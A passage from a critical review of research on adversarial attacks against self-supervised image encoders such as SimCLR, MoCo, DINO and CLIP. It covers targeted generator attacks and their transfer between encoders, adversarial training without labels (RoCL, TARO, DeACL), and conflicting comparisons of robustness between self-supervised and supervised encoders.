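The measure of distance between embeddings mattered as much as the generator. Lei and colleagues replaced the Euclidean (L2) distance in the loss with cosine distance, and then with InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss SimCLR uses. These results are for six encoders with the attacker's images from CIFAR-10:

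| Encoder | L2, CIFAR-10 / STL-10 | Cosine, CIFAR-10 / STL-10 | InfoNCE, CIFAR-10 / STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNCLR | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 11% / 10% |
| MoCo v2+ | 100% / 99% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 12% |
| MoCo v3 | 100% / 73% | 100% / 100% | 11% / 10% |
| ReSSL | 100% / 99% | 0% / 80% | 11% / 10% |
| SupCon | 100% / 100% | 11% / 71% | 10% / 10% |
| SimCLR | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 11% / 10% |

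With InfoNCE, the rates are about 10%, as they would be without an attack. Where the rate is 0% with cosine distance, the attack must have pushed even the target-class images into other classes, because a harmless perturbation would not have moved them.

Lei and colleagues suggest that cosine distance fails because it ignores the lengths of the embeddings. This may be part of the reason, but cosine distance gave perfect results on SimCLR and beat L2 on MoCo v3. The scale of the loss could be another cause. Cosine distance is at most 2, while Euclidean distance is unbounded, and their paper doesn't mention adjusting α for this difference. Cosine distance also worked in *Adversarial Illusions*, which reached success rates of over 99% using a cosine loss with PGD.

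Their explanation for InfoNCE is more convincing. A contrastive loss needs other examples to push away from, and there are no sensible ones here because every image has the same target. *AnyAttack* supports this explanation, since it gives each perturbation in a training batch a different target, uses the other targets as the examples to avoid, and successfully trains its network with a contrastive loss. L2 is the safest choice for a generator with one fixed target, but the results don't show that it is best for targeted attacks in general.

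### Other tasks, larger encoders and defences

An encoder can also be used for image search, where the system embeds a query and returns the images with the closest embeddings. Lei and colleagues altered the queries and looked at the top ten results. When the attacker's images came from CIFAR-10, average success was almost 100% on CIFAR-10, 97% on STL-10 and 80% on Animals-10. For MoCo v2+ on Animals-10, success was 99.9% in search and 27% in classification. The altered images may have come near the target without crossing the classifier's boundary, or the search test may be easier. Lei and colleagues do not say whether success required all ten results to match the target's class or only one.

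Changing the architecture had little effect. On a vision transformer trained with DINO on CIFAR-10, the same generator set-up had a success rate of nearly 100% on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 53% on Animals-10. Training on Animals-10 raised the Animals-10 rate to 87%.

The CLIP experiment is more important because CLIP was not trained on the small images in CIFAR-10. When the attacker used images from CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on almost 100% of images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and on 68% of those from Animals-10. When the attacker used images from STL-10, the success rate on Animals-10 was 97%. (The paper labels the rows of this table as the downstream data, but the accuracies under attack make sense only if the rows are the attacker's data.) CLIP's large and varied training set evidently did not protect it. The paper does not give the perturbation budget here either, so it is unclear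 how much noise the attack on CLIP needed.

Systems that produce text can have the same weakness if they use a public encoder to process images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes targeted attacks that compute gradients through only the vision encoder of such a system. In its example, the model describes a picture of a military tank as an ambulance.

Lei and colleagues tested fine-tuned encoders, and the attack mostly survived, but they tested no other defence, even though their threat model requires an attack to withstand common defences. Some evidence from related attacks suggests that defences could matter a great deal. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) used generative models to rebuild attacked images and combined the results from several rebuilt versions. This cut the success of adversarial illusions on the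 encoder ImageBind to nearly zero. But attackers can adapt to defences. In *Adversarial Illusions*, attacks designed to withstand JPEG compression succeeded 88% and 94% of the time despite it.

### Does the control extend to other encoders?

In the results so far, each generator was trained on the encoder it attacked. Lei and colleagues also trained generators on four of the encoders and tested the resulting images on classifiers built on the others. They measured this between-encoder transfer on CIFAR-10, where 10% again means no useful effect.

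| Tested on | From SimCLR | From SupCon | From MoCo v2+ | From SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | – | 84.8% | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| SupCon | 99.8% | – | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| MoCo v2+ | 98.2% | 71.0% | – | 53.5% |
| MoCo v3 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 99.1% | 57.6% |
| NNCLR | 63.1% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 20.7% |
| ReSSL | 80.3% | 65.9% | 97.0% | 90.8% |
| SwAV | 99.9% | 88.1% | 52.9% | – |
| W-MSE | 84.6% | 54.5% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
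| VibCreg | 19.6% | 59.4% | 68.1% | 3.6% |
| Average | 81% | 76% | 79% | 56% |

The paper's own averages, 61% to 83%, are higher than those given here because they include each generator's perfect score on the encoder it was trained on. Even without that score, the averages are very high for targeted transfer, but they are a poor guide to how well an attack transfers between any particular pair of encoders. The attack trained on SwAV succeeded 91% of the time on ReSSL but 4% of the time on VibCreg, which is lower than the rate with no attack.

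SupCon was trained with labels, yet attacks transferred to it more easily than to any other target, averaging 92% from the three self-supervised sources and 99.8% from SimCLR. This is good evidence that attacks on self-supervised encoders don't generally fail against label-trained ones. It is weaker evidence about ordinary supervised classifiers, because SupCon's loss is very similar to SimCLR's and the two encoders share an architecture and a set of training images.

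These results differ sharply from those of Pulfer and colleagues, who found that attacks mostly did not transfer between 18 separately trained encoders. One likely reason is the use of a generator, which has to produce changes that work for thousands of images. Such changes are less likely to exploit the quirks of one network. Naseer and colleagues attacked one supervised ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and tested the images on another, DenseNet-121. Targeted success was 1% with PGD and 82% with their generator. The unknown budget could be another reason for the difference.

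The ten encoders also shared an architecture and learned from the same small pictures. A 32×32 image contains so little detail that two encoders may end up relying on the same patterns. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Lei and colleagues ran no transfer tests with larger images or different training data.

Evidence from other work is mixed on whether shared training data helps attacks transfer. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of supervised networks on sets of images that overlapped to varying degrees, then ran untargeted attacks from one network on the other. The correlation between shared data and attack success was about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the dataset used here, it was −0.43, meaning that more shared data went with less success. They set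 ε to 0.3, nearly ten times a budget of 8/255, so their results may be weak evidence about subtle attacks.

AdvEncoder offers a more direct hint, although it is untargeted. Zhou and colleagues reported that its perturbations transferred between encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the encoders did not need to share training data for the attack to transfer in those tests. On the encoders it was trained to attack, its average success rate was similar for the two pretraining datasets, at about 79% for CIFAR-10 and 74% for ImageNet.

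Lei and colleagues think their generator learned to disrupt features that all the training methods have in common. In February 2026, three of the same researchers, Lei, Yang and Zhang, had argued almost the opposite. They proposed a defence that combines encoders trained with different self-supervised methods, reasoning that an attack would struggle to find weaknesses the encoders share. They evaluated it only against untargeted attacks. The transfer table suggests that the protection would depend heavily on which encoders the defender combined. SimCLR might pair well with VibCreg but poorly with SwAV.

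*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) gives direct evidence that an attack can reach its target on one encoder without making the image look like the target to an unrelated model. Yang and Zhou moved images towards the captions of target classes on six CLIP-type encoders. They measured how much this raised the target's score on a separate ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, and subtracted the average change for randomly chosen other classes. For comparison, they blended images equally with a real photograph of the target, which raised the score by about 5.4. At a budget of 4/255, attacks on the six encoders never raised it by more than 0.4. Even at 64/255, a very visible change, attacks on ordinary CLIP raised it by only about 0.8.

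Attacks on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, which are trained to resist perturbed images, did much better, with the best reaching 5.2 at 64/255. On ordinary CLIP, the ResNet-50 was no more likely to recognize the target in images that moved closer to the target caption. Yang and Zhou also tried PGD with 100 steps. This raised the highest similarity to the target from 0.49 to 0.63 on the attacked encoders, but the ResNet-50 recognized the target no more than before.

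## Which targets make an attack on unlabelled data effective?

The attacks described so far were meant to do harm, and they were effective if they made the model give an image the attacker's chosen label. Defenders also use attacks in adversarial training, where they attack their own model at every training step and train it to give the right output anyway. These attacks are effective if they make the trained model harder to fool, and the defender can use any target that achieves this.

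With labels, the standard recipe is the one Mądry and colleagues introduced along with PGD:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is a PGD attack on the model with its current weights θ, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images. An unlabelled image has no label y, so both parts need a loss that doesn't depend on y.

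### Adversarial training without labels

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) describes RoCL, a method built on SimCLR, as the first attempt to train a robust network without labels. RoCL takes two views of an image and perturbs one to raise the contrastive loss, which makes its embedding less like the other view's and more like those of other images in the batch. Training then treats the perturbed view as a third view of the same image and pulls the embeddings of all three together.

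To test the encoder, they froze it, trained a linear head on CIFAR-10, and attacked the whole classifier using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The classifier labelled 40.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.6% for an ordinary SimCLR encoder and 44.5% for a network adversarially trained with labels. Nearly all the percentages below are accuracies under an untargeted, white-box attack at 8/255, so higher is better for the defender. They don't measure transfer or resistance to targeted attacks.

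*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced a similar method, ACL, which trains on a clean pair of views and an attacked pair side by side. ACL served mainly as a starting point for adversarial training with labels.

Contrastive methods need large batches to supply enough other images for comparison. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* by building on BYOL, which uses only positive pairs. In their method, BYORL, the attack lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked view and the other view of the same image, and training raises it again. They reported robustness comparable to RoCL's. They also tried directly pulling together the network's outputs for the clean and attacked views, but found that this increased the risk of collapse, since an encoder that gives every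 image the same output is perfectly robust.

### Why the untargeted attack has no direction

*Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha et al., 2023) compares these methods on the same small network, a ResNet-18. Accuracy under PGD was 42.9% for RoCL and 39.4% for ACL, but only 32.3% for SimSiam with a simple untargeted attack and 16.2% for the paper's version of BYORL. The paper attributes the lower accuracies to the attack, which in positive-only learning pushes an image away from its own second view without pushing it towards anything.

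Cosine similarity ignores length, so the embeddings are like points on a globe, with the second view at the north pole. The positive-only loss depends only on latitude, so the attack moves the attacked view south, and every longitude is equally good. Other images are also on the globe, but they don't appear in the loss, so the attack isn't directed towards them. The encoder's local sensitivities and PGD's random starting noise determine the longitude. The attacked view may end up where no real image goes, and a model gains little from learning to handle it.

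The contrastive loss does supply a direction. Write z for the attacked view's vector, z₊ for its partner's and zₙ for those of the other images. If all the vectors have length 1, and we ignore the rescaling of z, the gradient that the attack follows is

$$\nabla_z \ell = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[-(1-w_+)\,z_+ + \sum_n w_n z_n\Big]$$

where each w is that image's share of the sum in the loss's denominator. The first term pushes z away from its partner and the second pulls it towards the other images. The weights favour images that are already similar. At a temperature τ of 0.1, an image with similarity 0.6 pulls about 55 times as hard as one with similarity 0.2. Kim and colleagues object that contrastive learning treats all pairs equally, but the weights show that it doesn't. A contrastive attack is already partly targeted, at the image's nearest neighbours.

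If this account is right, adding a target should help positive-only methods a lot and contrastive methods only a little.

### How TARO picks a target

TARO, the method Kim and colleagues propose, gives the attack another image from the batch to aim at. An earlier workshop version, *Targeted Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, noted that all previous label-free adversarial training had been untargeted. For SimSiam, whose training loss is L_ss, each step of the attack on a view t₁(x) is

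$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\big[-L_{ss}(t_1(x)+\delta^{k},\,t_2(x'))\big]\Big)$$

where x′ is the target image. The untargeted attack raises L_ss between the two views of x. This one lowers it between x and x′, as though they were two views of a single photograph. It is the embedding-matching attack from earlier, with SimSiam's own loss as the measure of distance.

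The defender wants a target that is similar to x but confusing. Labelled adversarial training had already suggested that examples near the boundaries between classes are the useful ones. Without labels there are no boundaries to measure, so TARO scores every candidate in the batch by

$$S(x,x')=H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(p'/\tau)\big)+\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

and takes the highest. The second term is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. In the first, p′ is the output of SimSiam's prediction network for x′. TARO treats its entries as if they were class scores and computes their entropy H, which is high when no entry stands out. (The published formula omits the minus sign that belongs in an entropy. Taken literally it would favour the least confusing candidates, but the text is clear that Kim and colleagues wanted high entropy.)

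For a photograph of an aeroplane, another clear photograph of an aeroplane would score well on similarity but probably badly on entropy. A white ship against a pale sky might score well on both. TARO excludes an image's own second view as a target, but it can't exclude other images of the same class because the data has no labels. It also rescales the similarity and entropy terms so that neither dominates.

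Training then pulls the clean view and the two attacked views towards one another. The target affects only how the defender makes the attacks. Kim and colleagues used ten PGD steps per attack and trained for 800 passes through the data. Choosing targets added less than 5% to the training time.

### How much does the choice of target matter?

These results are for CIFAR-10, with linear heads trained on clean images. Kim and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the models trained with random targets.

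| Method | Target in training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | None | 71.8% | 32.3% | 24.4% |
| SimSiam | Random | 73.3% | 42.9% | – |
| SimSiam | Chosen by TARO | 74.9% | 44.7% | 36.4% |
| BYOL | None | 72.7% | 16.2% | 0.01% |
| BYOL | Chosen by TARO | 84.5% | 31.2% | 22.0% |
| RoCL | None | 78.1% | 42.9% | 27.2% |
| RoCL | Random | 79.3% | 43.5% | – |
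| RoCL | Chosen by TARO | 80.1% | 45.4% | 28.0% |
| ACL | None | 80.0% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| ACL | Chosen by TARO | 78.5% | 39.7% | 35.8% |

For SimSiam, using a random image from the batch as the target gives 10.6 of the 12.4 points that TARO gains under PGD, so most of the benefit comes from having any target, and TARO's scoring adds the other 1.8. A random target also worked on a smaller dataset that the paper calls CIFAR-5, where it raised BYOL from 4.3% to 31.6% and SimSiam from 36.5% to 47.6%.

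The pattern reverses with RoCL. A random target adds about half a point, and the chosen one adds nearly two more. This is what we would expect if the contrastive attack already had a direction and could only gain from a better one. However, the gain mostly disappears under AutoAttack, where RoCL improves by less than a point and ACL gets very slightly worse. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues call the improvements for contrastive methods "less but consistent", which overstates the ACL result.

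The BYOL rows need some caution because BYORL had no official code. Kim and colleagues wrote their own, with a smaller network and ten attack steps instead of the 40 Gowal and colleagues used. They acknowledge that Gowal and colleagues got 37.9% with ten steps on a somewhat larger network. Adding a target raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.01% to 22.0%, which shows that it made training work where it had otherwise failed, but doesn't show that BYORL as published had no robustness. SimSiam is the better test, although its untargeted baseline is also Kim and colleagues' own.

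The score has two parts, and they also tried each part alone on SimSiam:

| Score used | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 78.4% | 40.4% | 32.5% |
| Similarity only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 36.1% |
| Both | 74.1% | 44.7% | 36.4% |

Choosing targets by similarity accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness. Choosing them by entropy alone gave lower accuracy under PGD than choosing them at random, but higher accuracy on clean images. The combined score beats similarity alone by 0.1 points under PGD and 0.3 under AutoAttack, differences too small to be meaningful when the results appear to come from single runs. The combined model's clean accuracy is 74.1% in this table but 74.9% in the main results.

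The score favours classes that are easily confused with the original image's class, but it also picks many targets from other classes. Kim and colleagues took the targets it had picked for aeroplane images and classified them with a separate network, adversarially trained with labels. That network labelled about a third of them as ships or birds, the two classes it most often confuses with aeroplanes. Kim and colleagues found a similar tendency for cars and deer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so random picking would already give ships or birds about a fifth of the time, which makes the result less surprising than they suggest. It also fits with random targets working almost as well as those the score picks.

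They also used t-SNE to plot the attacked embeddings in two dimensions. Embeddings from untargeted attacks stayed near clean images of their own class, while those from targeted attacks lay close to the borders between classes. The plot agrees with the explanation, but it covers a few examples from three classes, and t-SNE distorts distances.

On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, TARO raised SimSiam's accuracy under PGD from 13.3% to 22.2% and RoCL's from 17.2% to 18.9%. The difference in gains between the two kinds of method therefore persisted.

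### The two theorems

Kim and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, based on the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. Their first theorem is that the positive-only attack produces smaller perturbations than the contrastive attack, and their second is that a targeted attack produces larger ones than the positive-only attack. Larger perturbations in training would expose the model to a wider range of attacks. The theorems apply to a linear model with two classes, one positive pair and one negative pair, and use absolute differences in place of cosine similarity.

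For a linear function f(x) = w·x, a perturbation δ shifts the output by w·δ. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The positive-only attack maximises |w·δ|, so it must move every pixel with a nonzero weight by the full ε, because a smaller move would reduce |w·δ|. The perturbation therefore has size ε. The other two attacks have the same limit, so neither can produce a larger perturbation, and both theorems are false as stated.

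The other attacks can use less of the budget. Let g be the distance in output from x to the negative or target image. If g is more than ε‖w‖₁, both attacks use the whole budget to move towards that image. If g is smaller, the targeted attack stops when it reaches the target, and the contrastive attack gains nothing by going further.

The proofs confuse the perturbation that maximises a loss with the maximum value of that loss. A loss with an extra term can reach a higher value without a larger perturbation. The formula for the targeted attack in the second theorem also has the wrong sign, so it maximises the distance to the target.

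The same toy model does support the argument about direction. Suppose f(x) is 0.3, the boundary between the classes is at 0, and the budget allows a shift of 0.4. The positive-only attack can move the output to −0.1 or to 0.7. The loss is the same for both because each is 0.4 from the original output, but only −0.1 crosses the boundary. Moving to 0.7 pushes the image deeper into its own class. An attack with a target at −1 always moves the output to −0.1. With two classes, an undirected attack still has an even chance of going the right way, but an embedding with hundreds of dimensions has far more wrong directions.

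None of this touches the measured gains, which don't depend on the theorems.

### Is a target necessary?

A control in the RoCL paper suggests that leaving negatives out of an attack can't be the whole reason it fails. Kim, Tack and Hwang changed the loss that the attack maximises. With cosine similarity alone, which has no negatives, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.3% to 9.3%, as TARO's account predicts. But with squared distance alone, which also has no negatives and no preferred direction, accuracy was 40.1%. The training loss still contained negatives in every case, so this is not a test of positive-only learning.

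The stronger evidence comes from methods that train in two stages. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first trains a SimCLR encoder, the teacher, without attacks. The teacher gives each image a fixed vector. A second encoder, the student, then learns to match those vectors on clean images and to keep its embeddings steady under attack. The attack pushes the student's embedding away from the teacher's vector, without using a target image or negatives. The method, DeACL, reached 45.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for SimSiam with TARO's targets on a network of the same size.

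Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) refined this approach in *ProFeAT*. They argued that a robust student shouldn't copy a non-robust teacher too closely, and placed a small projection network between the student's embeddings and the part of the loss that compares the student with the teacher. Their attack is also untargeted. ProFeAT reached 47.0% on the small network, about the same as the 47.6% of TRADES, a standard method that uses labels. On a larger network, ProFeAT reached 52.0% and TRADES 51.6%.

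DeACL's attack has no more direction than SimSiam's, but this may matter less because the teacher's vectors are fixed. SimSiam's attack moves an image away from an embedding that keeps changing, in a network that can lower its loss by drifting towards collapse. DeACL's student can't do that because it has to match fixed and varied vectors. TARO's targets may partly compensate for SimSiam's instability, but this remains a guess, since Kim and colleagues did not compare TARO with DeACL or try their targets inside it. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a target makes the attack much more useful in positive-only training without a fixed teacher.

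### What this training achieves now

Recent work has mostly tried to make training faster. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, took 16 crops from each image instead of two and used "free" adversarial training, which uses the same gradient for the weight update and the attack step. Training took 97 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 934 for adversarially trained SimCLR. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 30.1%, above SimCLR's 12.6% but well below DeACL's 45.3%, so the progress is in speed. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their best model reached 46.3% accuracy on clean images and 13.9% under PGD.

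Those figures also depend on a head trained on attacked images. When Ghofrani and Jamshidi trained the head only on clean images, the accuracy of a slower version of their encoder under PGD fell from 28.5% to 9.0%. A customer who trains an ordinary linear probe on a downloaded hardened encoder may get much less protection than advertised.

Other researchers harden existing encoders to avoid retraining something like DINOv2 from scratch with attacks at every step. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) fine-tunes large pretrained encoders with DeACL's objective, using the original encoder as the teacher. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds ten learned vectors to the input of DINOv2's transformer and trains them on only 1,600 images, using untargeted attacks that disrupt the embedding as much as possible. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*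 (2026) applies a related method, FARE, to the encoders inside world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. FARE trains a copy of the encoder to give a perturbed image the same embedding that the frozen original gives the clean image.

Hardening an encoder can lower its accuracy on clean images. Lei and colleagues, in their February 2026 paper on combining encoders, cite an earlier defence, Gen-AF, which raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their design adds a third encoder trained only on clean images and relies on whichever part of the system is more confident. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, its average clean accuracy on that dataset was 93.6%, compared with 93.3% without the defence. However, it needs labels, and the owner has to run three encoders instead of one.

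## Are self-supervised encoders easier to attack than supervised ones?

Most encoders that people download have had no adversarial training. Since 2019, researchers have compared these encoders with supervised models and reached opposite conclusions. In the comparisons below, the attacks are untargeted and the attacker has white-box access to both the encoder and the head. Unless stated otherwise, percentages are accuracies under attack, so higher means more robust.

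### The case against contrastive encoders

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The first uses labels and cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss; the second uses labels and SupCon's contrastive loss; and the third uses SimCLR without labels. Each version trained for 1,000 passes through the data with nearly the same augmentations, and the results are averages of five runs. One of the attacks was FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step of size ε, while PGD takes many small ones.

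| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| Labels, SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% |
| No labels, SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% |
| SimCLR with likely false negatives removed | 93.5% | 33.6% | 19.3% |

Ordinary SimCLR came last under both attacks. PGD with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.25 gave the same order, with SupCon at 18.4%, cross-entropy at 15.7% and SimCLR at 8.3%. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR was last again, but SupCon no longer led. Under AutoAttack, cross-entropy scored 13.6%, SupCon 11.9% and SimCLR 8.7%.

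SimCLR also starts with lower clean accuracy, so Gupta and colleagues compared the share of clean accuracy that each model lost. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack removed 85% of SimCLR's accuracy and 81% of the cross-entropy model's, a fairly small difference. Their video experiments are more convincing because the self-supervised model, TCLR, started with higher clean accuracy than the supervised one. On UCF101, a dataset of human action clips, TCLR scored 75.5% on clean clips and the supervised model scored 59.4%. Under PGD at 1/255, TCLR fell to 6.3% and the supervised model to 15.6%.

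### Crowded classes on a sphere

SimCLR pushes each image's vector away from those of all the other images in the batch, which spreads the vectors evenly over the surface of a sphere. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the images it pushes away are false negatives, meaning they belong to the same class as the original. SimCLR's loss doesn't use labels, so it treats false negatives like any other image in the batch. SupCon uses labels to identify images of the same class and pulls them together.

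According to Gupta and colleagues, SimCLR is easier to attack than SupCon because its classes spread out until they meet. Many images therefore lie close to a boundary, and a small change moves them across it. SupCon gathers each class into a compact cluster with empty space around it. The researchers found that the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance between images of the same class for SupCon, but only 1.19 times for SimCLR.

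Their mathematical argument for this is loose, because it treats shares of the sphere's surface area as if they were distances. Their experiment is better evidence, because it intervened on the supposed cause. During SimCLR training, they stopped pushing away any image whose embedding was very similar to the original's, treating it as a probable false negative. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 as the embeddings became more reliable. This change closed a little over half of the gap to SupCon and brought SimCLR slightly above the ordinary cross-entropy model under both attacks (last row of the table).

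The explanation is still incomplete because robustness depends on how far the attacker can move an embedding as well as on its distance from the nearest boundary, as in the earlier guarantee for linear heads. Spreading the classes out shortens the distance to the boundary, but an encoder can still be hard to attack if the attacker can barely move its embeddings.

### Two results in the other direction

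In the earliest comparison, the self-supervised encoder was harder to attack. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compared AMDIM, a self-supervised method that matches features across different views of an image, with the same network trained with labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier gave each image the most common label among the 75 training images with the closest embeddings. Under attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the self-supervised version still classified 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 18.7% for the supervised version. On STL-10 the figures were 54.9% and 24.2%.

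Chen and colleagues attacked only images that each model had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised model classified 84.6% of images correctly and the supervised model 92.0%. Counting all images gives about 44% and 17%, respectively, so this selection doesn't explain the difference.

A weak attack is a more likely explanation, and probably accounts for much of the 51.9%. A nearest-neighbour vote has no useful gradient, so the attack moved the image's embedding towards those of 300 training images from another class. This resembles the targeted attacks described earlier, except that any wrong label counted as success. The attack ran for only ten steps. When Gupta and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy fell to 0.0% whether the classifiers were trained with or without labels. A second attack, which searched for the smallest perturbation that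 worked, needed one 1.8 times as large for the self-supervised model as for the supervised one on CIFAR-10, but it used the same indirect objective as the first.

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) wanted to see what an attack does to an embedding. For each encoder, they trained a separate diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce pictures from the encoder's embeddings. Features that recur in every picture generated from one embedding presumably come from that embedding.

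They then attacked a photograph of a dog using FGSM and generated pictures from the attacked photograph's embedding. With a supervised ResNet-50, the pictures showed a lion. With SimCLR and SwAV (a self-supervised method that sorts views into clusters of equal size), the pictures still showed dogs until the perturbation was large enough for a person to see.

The demonstration is striking, but it consists of a few examples and a single-step attack. The supervised encoder's generator was also less faithful. When Bordes and colleagues re-encoded the generated pictures, the original image ranked on average between fifth and sixth among the nearest neighbours for the supervised encoder, and almost always first for the other two. A generated picture of a dog also doesn't show that a classifier would have been right, because ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, and an embedding can move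 from one breed to another while still containing plenty of information about dogs. Bordes and colleagues marked the linear probe's mistakes separately for each picture.

### Why the comparisons disagree

In the largest recent comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested seven self-supervised models and one supervised model, and reported that their findings contradict those of Gupta and colleagues. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, had found no significant difference between DINO and a supervised model with the same architecture. All three groups ran PGD on public ImageNet models with a budget of about 0.25/255, so their results can be compared.

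| Model | Gupta and colleagues | Çağatan and colleagues | Rando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 28.2% | 35.4% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 10.9% | 26.8% | – |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 11.7% | 26.7% | – |
| ResNet-50, DINO | – | 25.9% | – |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 32.6% | 39.8% | – |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | – | 42.6% | – |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 59.6% | – | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | 39.9% | 45.1% | – |
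| ViT-B/16, DINO | 58.0% | 57.9% | 56.8% |

The first two columns largely agree on the four ResNet-50 models they share. In both, BYOL is ahead of the supervised model, while SimCLR and SwAV are well behind the supervised model. The gaps are smaller in the second column, probably because the attack was weaker. The two studies apparently used the same models, since their FGSM results are nearly identical (24.3% for SimCLR in both). But on SimCLR, Çağatan and colleagues' 40-step PGD did less damage than their one-step FGSM. A step size too large for such a small budget could cause this, but the paper doesn't report the step size.

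The claim of a contradiction rests mostly on averages over 34 attacks. One of these changes a single pixel and hardly hurts any model, while another reduces every model to 0% accuracy. Nearly half are universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image. Even in the overall average, DINO, SimCLR and SwAV scored slightly below the supervised model, so the statement that self-supervised models are consistently more robust doesn't match the paper's own numbers.

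The supervised baseline matters just as much. All three groups got nearly the same figure for the DINO transformer, but their supervised figures differ by 12 points for the transformer and by up to 16 for the ResNet-50. DINO therefore looks slightly worse than supervised training in one study and clearly better in another. The groups used downloaded models, and supervised models with the same architecture can have been trained quite differently.

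Changing the attack or its budget can also reverse which model is more robust. Gupta and colleagues found DINO just behind the supervised transformer under PGD at 0.25/255, but ahead of it under AutoAttack, with 51.5% accuracy to 47.0%. Under PGD at 1/255, DINO had 14.1% accuracy and the supervised model 27.5%. Rando and colleagues also saw DINO lose its lead at a larger budget. Under FGSM at about 8/255, its accuracy was 1.8% and the supervised model's was 17.3%, though PGD took both below 1%. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, had found a similar reversal when they added a self-supervised loss to adversarial training with labels. In its simplest form, this addition helped at small budgets and hurt at large ones.

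MoCo v3 is the strongest evidence against the idea that contrastive losses make encoders fragile. It is contrastive, yet on a ResNet-50 it was more robust than the supervised model. On a transformer, however, Gupta and colleagues found it much less robust than the supervised model. Çağatan and colleagues also tested the earlier versions and found that robustness rose with each version, from 18.0% for the first MoCo to 24.1% for the second and 42.6% for the third. They credit the added projection and prediction networks and the momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network. The momentum encoder can't explain the improvement, because the first MoCo already had one.

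They also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relationship with robustness. This weakens the part of Gupta and colleagues' explanation in which crowded classes make attacks easier, at least as a rule across training methods. SwAV fits the explanation because it also spreads embeddings evenly. DINO does not fit it, since it has no negatives but did about as badly as SimCLR on a ResNet-50.

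The ranking also depends on whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. Çağatan and colleagues moved their eight ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 and attacked them using FGSM at 0.25/255. With linear probes on frozen encoders, the supervised network was the most robust of the eight at 42.8%, and SwAV the least at 19.4%. When they fine-tuned the whole networks, the supervised one was the least robust at 62.3%, and SwAV the most at 79.9%.

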